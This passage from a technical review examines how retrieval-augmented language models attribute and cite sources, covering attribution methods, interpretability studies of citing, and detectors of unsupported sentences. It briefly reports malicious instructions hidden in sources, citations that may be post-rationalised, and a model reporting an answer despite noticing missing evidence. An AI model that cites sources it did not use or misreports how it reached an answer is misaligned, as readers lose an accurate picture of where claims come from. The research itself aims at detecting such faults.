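Here vᵢ is 1 if the selection includes sentence i and 0 otherwise, b is a constant, and the weight wᵢ is the sentence's score. The left-hand side converts a probability between 0 and 1 into a number of any size, which is easier to fit with a sum. The fitting method, LASSO, sets most of the weights to zero. This suits the task because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences, and it reduces the number of runs needed. In one example with 98 sentences, 32 runs were enough.

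Removing the sentences with the highest *ContextCite* scores usually lowered the statement's probability more than removing sentences chosen by several simpler methods, including one based on the model's attention. The method is also good at finding malicious instructions that have changed an answer. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid such instructions in the sources, it ranked them as the most influential text more than 95% of the time.

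This method can miss a source's influence when it passes through an earlier sentence of the answer. In the paper's example, a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." The age depends on a source, but the birth year is already in the answer when the model writes the age, so removing the source may have little effect. The same problem affects S2. Once S1 gives the revenue as 480 million euros, the model can calculate the growth without rereading the report's text, so the table with the 2024 figure may be the only source that gets a high score.

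### Why a supporting page can score near zero

Suppose the model gives S4 a probability of 0.90 when it has all its sources. The table shows leave-one-out scores for four situations, calculated from invented probabilities using natural logarithms.

| Situation | Probability after removal | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model does not know the year, and only the removed page gives it | 0.01 | 4.50 |
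| The model knows the year, and the removed page also gives it | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| The model does not know the year, and another page still gives it | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| The removed page has nothing to do with the year | 0.90 | 0.00 |

The removed page supports S4 equally well in the first three rows, but it gets a high score only in the first. A score near zero could mean that the page was irrelevant, that another page contained the same information, or that the model could produce the fact from memory.

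A low score also does not prove that the model ignored the page, since a model can use a page it does not need. This limits any rule that accepts a citation only if removing the source changes the answer, such as the one *The Deterministic Horizon* proposes for a system that advises on regulations. A sound ruling from that system could fail the test just because two paragraphs state the same requirement, or because the model learned the regulation in training.

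Abbas and colleagues measured how well removing passages identifies claims from memory, using labels from their own experiment. Leave-one-out had an AUC of 0.54–0.67 across the six models. *ContextCite*, which they ran only on Qwen2.5-7B, scored 0.51. They suggest that removing a passage takes away support for every possible answer at once, whereas editing it makes the model choose between two answers.

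The best signal in their comparison was the difference in the model's uncertainty with and without the passages, measured where the disputed value appeared in the answer. If the difference was small, the claim was more likely to have come from memory. The average AUC was 0.79, but a working system would not know which value to examine. When the researchers scanned every number in Qwen2.5-7B's answers, the AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67, and they concluded that flagging claims this way would not be worthwhile.

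This signal mostly detects what the model can produce from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could produce the value without any passages for 220 of the claims, but it followed the edited passage for 191 of those 220. So even proof that the Harrow model had learned the founding year in training would not show that it used that memory to write S4.

### Teaching a model the facts first

Researchers rarely know exactly what a model learned in its original training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, therefore gave three models further training on a known set of cybersecurity documents. For each of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, they then built a context from six passages, three from the documents used in the further training and three from documents left out of that training.

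Trinh and colleagues tested *ContextCite*, *AttriBoT* and two other attribution methods. None was designed to label the origin of a fact, so they added rules that turned the methods' scores into labels. The rules assume that if removing a relevant passage barely affects the answer, the passage's content is already in the model's memory. They evaluated the labels only on questions that a model, without any context, answered correctly after the further training but not before it.

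All four methods scored close to the 50% expected from random guessing, and the best reached 52%. The further training also changed which passages the methods ranked as most important. Agreement between the rankings before and after training was only 0.34 to 0.56, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings.

Scores from the three methods that measure changes in the answer's probability tended to fall after the model had learned the facts in the passages. A measure of influence should fall when the model relies less on a passage, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues had already warned that *ContextCite* would do this. Trinh and colleagues treat the fall as a fault, because the passages support the answers as well as they did before. The main difficulty is interpreting the lower scores, since a useful passage can then look irrelevant.

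The labels in this study record which documents the model was trained on, but a model can still draw its answer from a supplied passage that was in its training data. Some passages may also have been of little use for the question, which would give them low scores whatever their origin. The near-chance results are therefore good evidence that the scores do not reveal what a model has learned, but they do not directly measure which source it used for an answer.

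### Comparing the model's internal states

A model can produce the same sentence in two runs through different internal calculations. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for such differences in nine models. They ran each model with and without a passage and recorded its hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. At each selected layer, they subtracted one state from the other and reduced the difference to a single number. A simple classifier used these numbers to predict whether the passage had been in the model's training data.

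The classifier's AUC ranged from 0.71 to 0.95 across models. Methods that used only the probability the model assigned to the passage's text reached at most 0.60. The signal remained when the researchers compared passages on similar topics, so it does not merely reflect the model's familiarity with a subject.

The classifier predicts whether the model has seen a passage before, and Yu and colleagues state that this does not prove where any individual answer came from. A model may take an answer from a passage in the prompt even if it saw the same text in training, or recall a fact from training even when the passage is new to it. If the trade association's page was in the Harrow model's training data, the method might detect that, but S4 could still have come from the page in the prompt.

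Even the labels for "seen" and "unseen" are uncertain. In the main experiment, the seen passages came from copies of Wikipedia made before March 2017, and the unseen ones dated from after January 2018. The models came out years later, so they may well have trained on the newer passages too. If so, part of the signal could reflect the age of the text. On another dataset, MIMIR, the method performed at chance, with an AUC of 0.48–0.55. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the way MIMIR separates seen from unseen text, which suggests that the high scores also depend on how a dataset separates the two. They recommend new experiments that force a model to use either its context or its memory, so that the true source of each answer is known.

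## What happens inside a model when it cites or names its source

A model might cite source 3 for Harrow's founding year because it took the year from that page, or only because the page and the question both mention Harrow Pumps. To find the difference inside the model, researchers have traced the computation that leads to a citation, tested what determines the model's reply when someone asks where an answer came from, and trained classifiers to predict the answer's origin from the model's hidden states.

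### Attention, the cache and activation patching

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers that update a hidden state for each token. Each layer has attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Many researchers regard the feed-forward blocks as the main store of facts from training.

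For each token, the attention heads use a key and a value. Later tokens use the key to determine how much attention to give the token, and they take information from the value. The model saves both in a key-value cache so that it does not have to recompute them for every new token. The cache entries for a token also contain information from the text before it, so the question "What is the capital of France?" leaves different entries after different documents.

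Activation patching copies an internal state from one run of a model into another. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a browser tool that lets non-experts try the method, uses the example of a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The user runs the Colosseum prompt again but replaces one hidden state, at a chosen layer and token, with the state from the Eiffel Tower run. If the model answers "Paris", that state carried the information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

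Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the direction of copying matters. Suppose a behaviour requires two components, A and B. Copying A into a run that lacks the behaviour has no effect, because B is still missing, but copying a faulty A into a run that has the behaviour breaks it. They also warn that patching finds only the components that deal with the difference between the two prompts, and that the results may not hold for other kinds of prompt.

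### How one model decides to cite

Van Dort and Heuss (2026) applied patching to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in *How Do LLMs Cite?* They ran each question once with a short document that contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and once with a sentence of the same structure about something else. They prompted the model to put "[1]" after information from the document or, if the document was irrelevant, to answer from its own knowledge without a citation.

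After the answer, the model normally writes either an opening bracket, which starts a citation, or a full stop. Van Dort and Heuss measured its preference as a difference between two logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens:

d = logit of the opening bracket − logit of the full stop

They then expressed the effect of each patch as a share of the gap between the two runs:

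score = (d after the patch − d with the irrelevant document) / (d with the relevant document − d with the irrelevant document)

For example, d might be 3 with the relevant document and −5 with the irrelevant one, a difference of 8. A patch that raises d from −5 to −1 recovers 4 of those 8 points, so it scores 0.5.

Many components contributed to the decision, in roughly three stages:

1. **Matching the entity.** The first feed-forward block enriches the state of "Uganda" in the document, and the model passes this information on to "Uganda" in the question. The question has the same words in both runs, but swapping the state at that one word was enough to restore or break citing.
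2. **Processing in the middle layers.** Many attention heads and feed-forward blocks in layers 10–20 each have some effect. Corrupting a single head, number 8 in layer 15, removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour. Restoring a single head typically recovered only 10–30%.
3. **Deciding late.** Components in later layers raise the score of the bracket relative to the full stop. The measure cannot show whether a component encourages the citation or discourages the end of the sentence.

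Citing was therefore easy to disrupt and hard to induce. Heimersheim and Nanda describe this pattern for behaviours that need several components at once.

Van Dort and Heuss conclude that the model relies heavily on a shallow shortcut, matching names between the document and the question. Their design makes this hard to establish because the relevant documents named the entity in the question and the irrelevant ones were about something else, so matching names was a reliable way to follow the instructions. For a question about Uganda's capital, a better test would include a document that mentions Uganda but not its capital. The conclusion is still plausible because, in experiments by Wallat and colleagues, planting a few matching words in a document was often enough to get it cited.

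### Whether citing depends on answering

Van Dort and Heuss found that the model's internal state at the answer token, here "Kampala", was not among the states that most influenced the citation. They had expected it to have a strong influence, as would be likely if the model cited a document because it had taken the answer from it. They suggest that citing can run in parallel with answering, so a correct answer followed by a citation gives a misleading impression of how the model produced them.

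This evidence is suggestive but indirect. Van Dort and Heuss also report that signals from earlier layers gather at the final answer tokens, which seems to conflict with the idea that the answer plays only a weak role. The two findings may be compatible, because the model predicts the next token from the last position in the text, so any signal that leads to a citation has to reach that position, whether or not the answer's content influenced it.

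A weak patching effect can also mean that other parts of the model compensate. Yu and colleagues used a classifier to detect signs that a passage was in the training data. Patching the state at the last token changed the classifier's AUC by less than 0.01, but adding noise to whole blocks of layers at every token lowered it by as much as 0.41. Van Dort and Heuss did not map the components that produce the answer, so they could not check how many also take part in citing.

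A citation can be faithful even if the model produces the answer and chooses the citation through separate processes. The model may take "Kampala" from the document and, independently, cite the document because it mentions Uganda. The document then did influence the answer, but the citation is not evidence of that, because the model might have cited the document even if it had not used it for the answer.

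### Turning citations up and down

Van Dort and Heuss next tried to correct the model's citations by strengthening or weakening the outputs of the components they had found. They multiplied the outputs by 1.2 for components that promote citing, which recovered more than 90% of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. They multiplied the outputs by 0.6 for components that citing depends on, which removed 9 of 13 spurious citations with a slight loss of accuracy.

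On the full set of single-document questions, strengthening the outputs produced more correct citations but also slightly more spurious ones. The adjustment apparently changes how readily the model cites but does little to help it judge when a citation is right.

The team also tried the adjustment, without retuning it, on 6,808 HotpotQA questions that require several documents. A response counted as correct only if it cited every required document and no others. The share of correct responses rose from 0.1% to 2.4%. Some responses failed only because they used the wrong format, such as "from Document 1" instead of the required mark.

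The share of correct answers on HotpotQA also rose, from 0.55 to 0.64. If the components controlled only citing, adjusting them should not have improved the answers, so some components may also help the model use the documents. The adjusted model may instead have written more text, which would be more likely to contain the expected words.

### Asking a model where its answer came from

A user who doubts a citation can ask the model for its source. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, studied what determines the model's reply, which they call a source report. They tested two OLMo models and two Qwen3 models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on a pool of 155 simple facts. The prompt told the models to use a relevant document even if it contradicted what they knew, and otherwise to answer from their own knowledge. After each answer, the model had to name either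 the document or its own knowledge as the source. The table shows the expected results for the question "What is the capital of France?"

| Document | Answer | Reported source |
|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris. | Paris | Document |
| The capital of France is Tokyo. | Tokyo | Document |
| The capital of Canada is Ottawa. | Paris | Own knowledge |
| Snow melted slowly on the hills. | Paris | Own knowledge |

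Afendulev and colleagues considered three explanations for these reports. The model might reread the document when asked about the source. It might check whether its answer agrees with what it learned in training. Or it might use information it stored in the cache while answering.

To test whether models reread the document when asked for their source, researchers let each model answer, then deleted the document from the cache or replaced it with another before asking where the answer came from. None of the four models ever changed the source it reported, even though they could quote the replacement document. For example, a model that had answered "Paris" from memory still reported its own knowledge as the source when the replacement document stated that Paris was the capital.

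They then took pairs of runs with the same question and answer, where the document supported the answer in only one run. They copied the cached keys and values for the question and answer from one run into the other and left the document unchanged. In every case, the report changed to match the run that supplied the cache. As a control, they copied the cache from a run with the same type of document, and no report changed. The answer was worded identically in both runs, so the model judging the answer against its own knowledge cannot explain the change.

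With paragraphs from Wikipedia instead of single sentences, 97.2–100% of the reports followed the copied cache. The report thus depends on a trace the model leaves while processing the question and answer. This applies to systems that keep their cache. If a system dropped the retrieved pages and processed the conversation again, it would create a new trace, and its model might give a different report.

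Afendulev and colleagues also changed reports without copying a whole cache. They calculated the average difference in cached values between runs with supporting documents and runs with irrelevant ones, then added or subtracted that difference in runs about other types of fact. At one fixed strength, this reversed 98.9–100% of the reports from the two smaller models. Random changes of the same size reversed at most 1.1%.

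### Evidence that was available or evidence that was used

The trace might record which source the model used, or only that the document contained the answer. Afendulev and colleagues don't determine which, and their first and third examples show why the distinction matters. The model had already learned that Paris is the capital of France, so it may have answered from memory even though the document gave the same answer. It named the document as its source, and no one checked whether that was true. The "Tokyo" report is different because the model would hardly have given that answer without the document.

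The study also kept only runs in which the model gave the expected answer and report. These made up 92–100% of runs in most conditions, and 81–82% for one model with irrelevant documents. Selecting runs this way gives each experiment a clear starting point, but it means the results explain how reports arise without measuring how often they are accurate.

In three of the four models, copying only the question's cache entries changed 75–100% of the reports, while copying only the answer's entries changed at most 3%. Much of the trace therefore exists before the model writes any of the answer. This is consistent with the trace recording that a relevant document is available. But the question's entries include the position from which the model predicts the first word of the answer, so they could also contain a choice of source.

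When the team applied the same adjustment while the model was answering, 51–71% of answers switched from the document's value to the remembered one, and 73–85% switched the other way, in both cases contrary to the prompt's instructions. The trace is therefore connected to the choice of source. However, making a document seem irrelevant would also lead a model to ignore it, so this result does not establish what the trace records.

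### Reading the source with a probe

Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, avoid the model's own account altogether. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from hidden states, to tell whether an answer came from the prompt or from memory. To get reliable labels, they built a dataset called AttriWiki in which only one of the two sources should be available:

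1. Take a Wikipedia passage and choose a name from it, such as Mary Shelley in a passage about *Frankenstein*.
2. Test in three ways whether the model can supply the name without seeing it.
3. If it can, remove the name from the passage, so that the model has to use its memory. If it cannot, leave the name in and remove a different one, so that the model has to use the passage.
4. Add an unfinished sentence, such as "The author of the novel Frankenstein is named", and record the hidden states as the model completes it.

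This produced 24,000 to 27,000 examples for each of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The main probe combines states from all layers, weighted mostly toward the middle and upper ones. Its F1 score, averaged over the two classes, was 0.91–0.92 at the first generated token and 0.94–0.96 at the end of the name. Classifiers given only the text of the passage scored 0.65–0.68, so the wording was partly predictive but could not account for the probe's performance.

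The table shows how the probe, reading the first generated token, did on other material without further training.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Questions with no passage | 96–99.6% correctly classified as memory |
| Unknown facts, with a passage that contains the answer | 92–99.6% correctly classified as context |
| Known facts, with an unrelated passage | 92% classified as memory |
| Known facts, with an unrelated passage that contains the answer's words | 72% correctly classified |
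| Passages that contradict the model's memory | F1 of 0.77–0.81 |

A classifier that only checked whether a passage was present could do well on the first two tests but would fail the third. The drop in the fourth suggests that the probe partly responds to the answer's words appearing in the prompt. On the contradicting passages, the probe did better than an earlier one that other researchers had trained on such conflicts, which scored 0.64–0.76. It did poorly on facts about companies, with F1 scores of 0.37–0.63. AttriWiki has almost no facts about which company owns which product, and the probe might also do poorly on an answer about Harrow Pumps.

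When the model could answer from memory and the passage also contained the answer, the probe classified 87.1% of answers as coming from the passage. Brink and colleagues take this to mean that models usually rely on the passage when either source would be enough. They may be right, since most claims in Abbas and colleagues' fact-editing experiments also followed the passages. But AttriWiki has no examples where both sources contain the answer. The answer appears in the passage in all of its context examples and none of its memory examples, so the probe may have learned to detect whether the passage contains the answer, regardless of whether the model used it.

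Each model also needs its own probe. Adding Qwen2.5-7B to the study required $2.33 to generate data and up to about ten hours on one graphics processor. A developer can easily afford this, but outsiders cannot probe a commercial model whose hidden states are not public.

### How far to trust a model's own account

For S4, the three methods could all point to source 3 even if the founding year came from the model's memory. The page names Harrow Pumps, so the model is likely to cite it. The page also gives 1974, so the model would probably name the page if asked, and a probe might well classify the year as coming from the prompt. None of these studies had an independent way to tell where an answer came from when both the page and the model's memory could have supplied it.

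A report of "own knowledge" may be more useful to the reader. In the experiments by Afendulev and colleagues, models gave this report when the document did not contain the answer, so it could indicate that a claim needs an outside source. Its reliability in ordinary use is unknown because the study used only one wording of the source question, conversations of fewer than 300 tokens, and simple facts with short answers. A claim like S5, which compares figures from several sources and adds an unsupported cause, has no single origin to name.

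Longer tasks may involve different internal processes. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) examined two Llama models, including the one van Dort and Heuss used, as they wrote reports from up to 15 documents. The feed-forward blocks made larger updates when the models wrote citations that the documents supported. Dassen and colleagues think that knowledge stored in the models confirmed what the documents stated. But the size of an update does not show what information it carries, so some of these citations could also be post-rationalised.

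Some patterns changed with model size. In the 3-billion-parameter model, the updates from attention and the feed-forward blocks were more closely aligned when a citation was correct. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the features behind the best detector showed the reverse. That detector had an AUC of only 0.737, so it would be a weak guide to whether any single citation is correct.

Conversation length and memory can also affect how a model identifies sources. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether Gemma 3 and Llama models could identify where an item came from. The models were almost always right when each trial stood alone, but the pattern of errors changed after a delay, and corrective feedback weakened the link between their confidence and their accuracy.

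There is less evidence from larger commercial models, and it concerns a different kind of report. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers put a random word in Claude's reply and asked the model whether it had meant to say that word. Claude models usually answered, correctly, that they had not. When the researchers also inserted a representation of the word into the model's earlier internal states, Claude was more likely to say it had meant the word. Its answer therefore depended partly on those earlier states, and altering them could make the answer wrong.

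## Detecting unsupported sentences

No source mentions the export contracts in S5, so ideally the reader would never see that claim under a citation. A RAG system can try to catch such claims by running a detector on each answer before displaying it. The detector scores each sentence, or the whole answer, on how likely it is to lack support, and the system flags scores above a threshold. These detectors check only for missing support, so even a perfect one would flag S5 but pass S4.

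### Absent claims and contradicted claims

*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) contains nearly 18,000 answers that six language models wrote from supplied material. The models answered everyday questions, summarised news articles, and described restaurants and bars from structured data. Annotators marked the words that the material did not support, labelling them a conflict if they contradicted the material and baseless information if their content was absent from it. In one conflict, the source recommended weeks 24 to 30 of pregnancy for the best 3D ultrasound pictures, but the model wrote weeks 20 to 32.

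The export contracts in the Harrow answer are baseless information. If the model had misread the table and given the 2024 revenue as 40 million euros, the error would be a conflict. Either kind can also be subtle, as when a model adds an inferred detail (baseless information) or replaces a term with a more severe one (conflict).

About 43% of the answers contained at least one marked passage, and baseless information was much more common than conflict with the material. The annotators judged whether the material supported a passage, not whether the passage was true, so they also marked details that may well be true but were not in the material, such as the name of a local official. Two annotators agreed 91.8% of the time on whether an answer had a fault, but only 78.8% of the time on which words were faulty.

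A detector can be good at finding baseless text but bad at finding text that conflicts with the input. *Hallucination Span Detection with Input-Side Evidence Alignment* (2026) describes a method that matches the answer's text to the input by comparing internal representations. The method found 76–83% of the baseless text but only 16–18% of the conflicting text. The paper suggests that baseless text stands out because nothing in the input resembles it. A false "40 million" would be harder to detect this way because the text around it matches the table.

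According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public RAG benchmark in which people marked errors finely enough to test detectors word by word. Many of the results below depend on it. Its answers come from 2023 models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2, so detectors may perform differently on current models' mistakes.

### The main kinds of detector

| Detector | What goes in | What comes out | What it tends to miss |
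|---|---|---|---|
| Model uncertainty | The probabilities the model gave its own words | A score for how unsure the model was | Errors that the model writes confidently |
| Agreement across samples | Several answers to the same prompt | A score for how well they agree | Errors that recur in every sample |
| Entailment model or trained fact-checker | A claim and the passages | A support score | Support that is spread over several passages |
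| LLM judge | The answer, the passages and instructions | A verdict, sometimes with the faulty words | Errors that involve long sources |
| Internal-state probe | A model's hidden states as it writes or reads the answer | A probability that something is unsupported | Often, which sentence is at fault |
| Context removal | The answer, with and without the passages | A score for how much the passages help to predict each sentence | Invented claims that suit the topic |

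Predictive entropy, a common measure of a model's uncertainty, is the average negative log-probability of several sampled answers. Semantic entropy first groups answers with the same meaning, so that differences in wording don't count as uncertainty. In *Why Uncertainty Estimation Methods Fall Short in RAG*, Soudani, Kanoulas and Hasibi (2025) found that such measures mostly became less reliable once the prompt contained retrieved text. They set out five conditions for a good measure. For example, if a model names Wembley as Manchester United's stadium and repeats this after reading a page that names Old Trafford, its uncertainty should rise. Existing measures met only two of the five.

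Uncertainty is also a poor guide to support in principle, since a model can assign high confidence to a fact that no passage contains. *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues) criticises earlier methods for confusing truth with support. *Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (2025) points out that existing scores are mostly based on the model's writing, although systems that search repeatedly can also go wrong in choosing search queries and documents.

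**Agreement across samples.** SelfCheckGPT, the best-known method of this kind, treats disagreement between repeated answers as a sign that the model made something up. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2026) tested it with three samples on RAGTruth's questions. It caught more than 90% of the faulty answers, but only 21% of its flags were right. These figures imply that it flagged over three quarters of all the answers. The samples apparently came from different models than the answers, so part of the disagreement may reflect differences between models.

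**Fact-checkers and LLM judges.** Chen and colleagues also built a benchmark, TRIVIA+, with sources of up to 94,000 characters. An LLM judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had an F1 score of 0.69 on it, and a smaller model they trained on labelled examples scored 0.66. The judge's score fell from 0.71 on sources under 1,000 characters to 0.62 on sources over 5,000, and the trained model's fell from 0.73 to 0.50. One method that uses a model's attention could not process 14–22% of the answers because their sources were too long.

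The source of a benchmark's errors and labels can make a detector look far better than it is. On HaluEval, for which researchers asked a model to write false answers, the trained detector reached an F1 of 0.996. Errors that a model makes on request are evidently easier to detect than those it makes by accident. When Chen and colleagues replaced the human labels on TRIVIA+ with labels from a language model, the F1 of one version of the judge rose from 0.69 to 0.93 because the labels now came from a system similar to the judge.

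LLM judges have improved as their underlying models have improved. On RAGTruth's questions, 33% of the flags GPT-4-turbo raised in the original study by Niu and colleagues were correct, compared with 48% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, though part of the improvement may come from a better prompt. Both models are now old, and a current one would probably do better.

Earlier probes read the internal states of the model that wrote the answer, so they need access to that model. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) instead give the passages, the question and the finished answer to a separate open model, which they call the observer. They average the observer's hidden states over the words of the answer at one middle layer, and a simple classifier turns the average into a probability. They trained the classifier on 15,090 labelled answers from RAGTruth.

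The probe's AUC on RAGTruth's test answers was 0.879–0.894 across four observers. The same probe worked for answers from all six models, and leaving a model out of the training data lowered the AUC by only about 0.02. When Rathmayr and colleagues asked the observers whether any part of the answer was unsupported, the AUC was 0.418–0.728. The hidden states therefore contained information missing from the observers' replies. The probe gives one score for the whole answer, so it might indicate that something in the Harrow answer is wrong, but it could not identify S5.

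LettuceDetect, a model trained to mark unsupported words, can also detect unsupported sentences. Its AUC was 0.864 alone, and averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.924.

### Removing the context

A passage that supports a sentence usually makes the sentence easier to predict. Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, uses this to test each sentence of a finished answer. A language model, the scorer, computes the probability of the sentence's tokens twice, once with all the retrieved passages in its input and once with none. The score is the average difference:

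gap(y) = (1/n) · Σ [log p(yₜ | c, earlier text) − log p(yₜ | earlier text)]

Here y is a sentence of n tokens, yₜ is one of them, and c stands for the passages. The earlier text is the part of the answer before that token. A small gap means the passages did little to make the sentence more likely, so the detector flags the sentence.

Suppose the scorer gives the tokens of S3, on the industry's growth, an average log-probability of −0.6 with the sources and −2.1 without them. The gap is 1.5, so S3 passes. A sentence that only claimed new export contracts might have averages of −1.9 and −2.0, a gap of 0.1, and would be flagged. But S5 combines that claim with a comparison to the industry that the sources do support, so the average gap over the whole sentence might be large enough for S5 to pass.

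Other researchers had already used such gaps to score whole answers. Bouke found that sentence-level scoring raised the AUC for finding unsupported sentences by 0.033 to 0.071 on three benchmarks: a sample of 600 RAGTruth answers, 884 meeting summaries from TofuEval, and 598 short answers from RAGBench, mostly to biomedical questions.

The gap alone, which needs no training, had an AUC of 0.717 to 0.745 on RAGTruth, depending on which of six scorers computed it. Perplexity, which measures how unlikely a sentence is according to the scorer when the passages are present, reached only 0.597 to 0.666. Bouke also trained a small classifier on the gap, perplexity, sentence length and the effect of removing each passage separately. The classifier had a best AUC of 0.773 and detected baseless information and conflicts about equally well, unlike the alignment method above.

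The table compares both versions, each using the largest scorer, with three methods that are more accurate on the same sentences. AlignScore is a trained fact-checker like MiniCheck.

| Method | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap with classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
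| LLM judge | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

MiniCheck scored 0.831 in Bouke's test on RAGTruth, far above the 0.663 that Rathmayr and colleagues measured on the same dataset. Much of the difference is probably because Bouke gave it one sentence at a time, while Rathmayr and colleagues had it judge whole answers.

### What the context test costs and where it fails

With the smallest scorer, computing the gap takes about 429 billion arithmetic operations per sentence, roughly 2% of the LLM judge's 20,376 billion, but the AUC is only 0.717. The classifier's best AUC, 0.773, required a scorer almost ten times as large and seven passes over each answer, for a total of 17,897 billion operations, nearly as many as the judge. MiniCheck was more accurate than either version and used only 717 billion. The gap's main advantage is therefore that developers can use it without a trained fact-checker and need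 labelled examples only to set the threshold.

The test did worst on RAGBench. According to Bouke, this is because a scorer can often answer a short factual question from memory, so removing the passage hardly changes the probability of a well-supported sentence. S4 could trigger a false alarm if the scorer can produce Harrow's founding date from memory.

Memory is probably not the whole explanation, because MiniCheck makes no such comparison and its AUC also fell to 0.647 on RAGBench. RAGBench had the longest sources of the three benchmarks, and the software cut off the end of about a quarter of them. The question format does not explain the drop, since the classifier reached 0.800 on RAGTruth's questions.

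The test can also miss an invented sentence that fits the topic well, because passages about Harrow's sales make almost any sentence about its sales more likely.

### Why a good AUC can still give poor alarms

Suppose a system produces 1,000 sentences, of which 100 are unsupported. A detector catches 80% of the unsupported sentences and wrongly flags 20% of the supported ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
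|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Supported | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 260 | 740 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 260 flags (31%) are correct, even though a detector like this would have an AUC of around 0.80, higher than the context test achieved on any benchmark. Most flags are wrong because there are nine times as many supported sentences as unsupported ones, so even a modest false-alarm rate produces more false flags than correct ones.

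The share of flags that are right is the detector's precision. It depends on the share of unsupported sentences that the detector catches (r), its false alarm rate (f) and the base rate of unsupported sentences (b):

precision = r·b / (r·b + f·(1 − b))

AUC does not depend on b, because it compares one unsupported sentence with one supported sentence, however rare the unsupported ones are.

In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) used Qwen-2.5-32B to check 6,921 claims from real answers in RAGTruth. Of these, 1,206 overlapped with text that annotators had marked as faulty. The checker's AUC was 0.881. At the chosen threshold, it caught 86% of the faulty claims, but 1,549 of its 2,584 flags were wrong, a precision of 40%. A much stricter threshold raised precision only to 46%.

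About 17% of those claims were faulty. If only 5% had been, the same rates would have given a precision of about 14%. Switching to a more careful model may therefore increase the share of alarms that are false, even though the detector has not changed. The base rate varies a lot between models. In RAGTruth's question-answering part, the share of faulty answers ranged from 4.4% for GPT-4 to 51.2% for Llama-2-7B, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). Rathmayr and colleagues' probe shows the same effect. Its best F1 over all six models was 0.763, but its F1 was only 0.40 for the two models with faults in about 10% of their answers.

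### When a flag is worth its cost

Low precision may be acceptable if missing an error is much worse than raising a false alarm. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed error cost c. If a share p of the flags is right, the average flag saves p·c and costs 1 − p. Flagging pays when the saving is larger:

p·c > 1 − p

p > 1 / (1 + c)

If missing an unsupported sentence is as harmful as a false flag, flagging is worthwhile only when more than half of the flags are correct. If a miss is three times as harmful, a quarter is enough. The 260 flags in the example include 80 correct ones and 180 false ones, so they are worthwhile only if a miss is more than 2.25 times as harmful as a false flag.

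Abbas and colleagues applied this rule to claims that came from the model's memory, which they had identified by changing facts in the passages. Their detector compared the model's uncertainty with and without the passages. It flagged a claim to warn readers that the citation might misstate where the claim came from, so a false flag cast doubt on a claim that came from the passages.

Flagging did not help any of the six models when a wrong flag and a missed claim from memory counted as equally bad. Between 84% and 99% of the claims came from the passages, so a system that flagged nothing was already right about most of them. Under this weighting, flagging helps only if its precision is above 0.5, and precision never rose above 0.45. Qwen2.5-14B came closest because more of its claims came from memory, not because the detector worked better on it.

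Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that weighting missed claims and false flags equally may be wrong. A missed claim misleads the reader about its origin, whereas a false flag only leads the reader to check a sound citation. When they weighted a miss three times as heavily as a false flag, flagging reduced the total weighted error by 32% for Qwen2.5-14B, by 7% and 3% for two other models, and not at all for the remaining three. The largest reduction, 46%, required a five-to-one weighting and flags on 35% of the claims. The rule also gives each false flag the same weight however many there are, which would be too optimistic if readers learn to ignore frequent warnings.

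### Finding the right repair

The harm from a false flag depends on what the system does with flagged claims. Deleting a supported claim does more harm than putting a question mark beside it, so a system that deletes flagged claims needs a more precise detector than one that only marks them.

It also matters whether the retrieved passages contain the evidence the answer needed. *RECTIFY* (2026), a tool for diagnosing faulty answers, examines retrieval before support, because support is hard to interpret when the evidence is weak. It leaves a response alone if the model rightly declined to answer. When the passages were sufficient, *Doctor-RAG* (2026) keeps them and has the model redo its reasoning from the first faulty step, without another search.

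If the evidence is missing, the system can search again. *Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) studied Qwen3-32B on tasks where the model could look up a missing fact but sometimes answered without doing so. In one case, a candidate needed three "yes" entries to qualify. Lucas had three, while Emma had two and a missing entry. The model noted that another "yes" would make Emma qualify too, but still reported Lucas as the established answer.

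The study then restarted the model from the same points with different replies to the missing lookup. The model corrected every selected claim when the reply contained the deciding evidence, and none when it contained no information. In this setup, another chance to reason was not enough without the missing fact. A second model setup never made the error, so the experiment does not show how common the error is.

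For S5, the system could search for news of Harrow's export contracts and cite any report that the contracts drove the growth. If it finds none, it should drop the explanation.

### Deleting, replacing and rewriting

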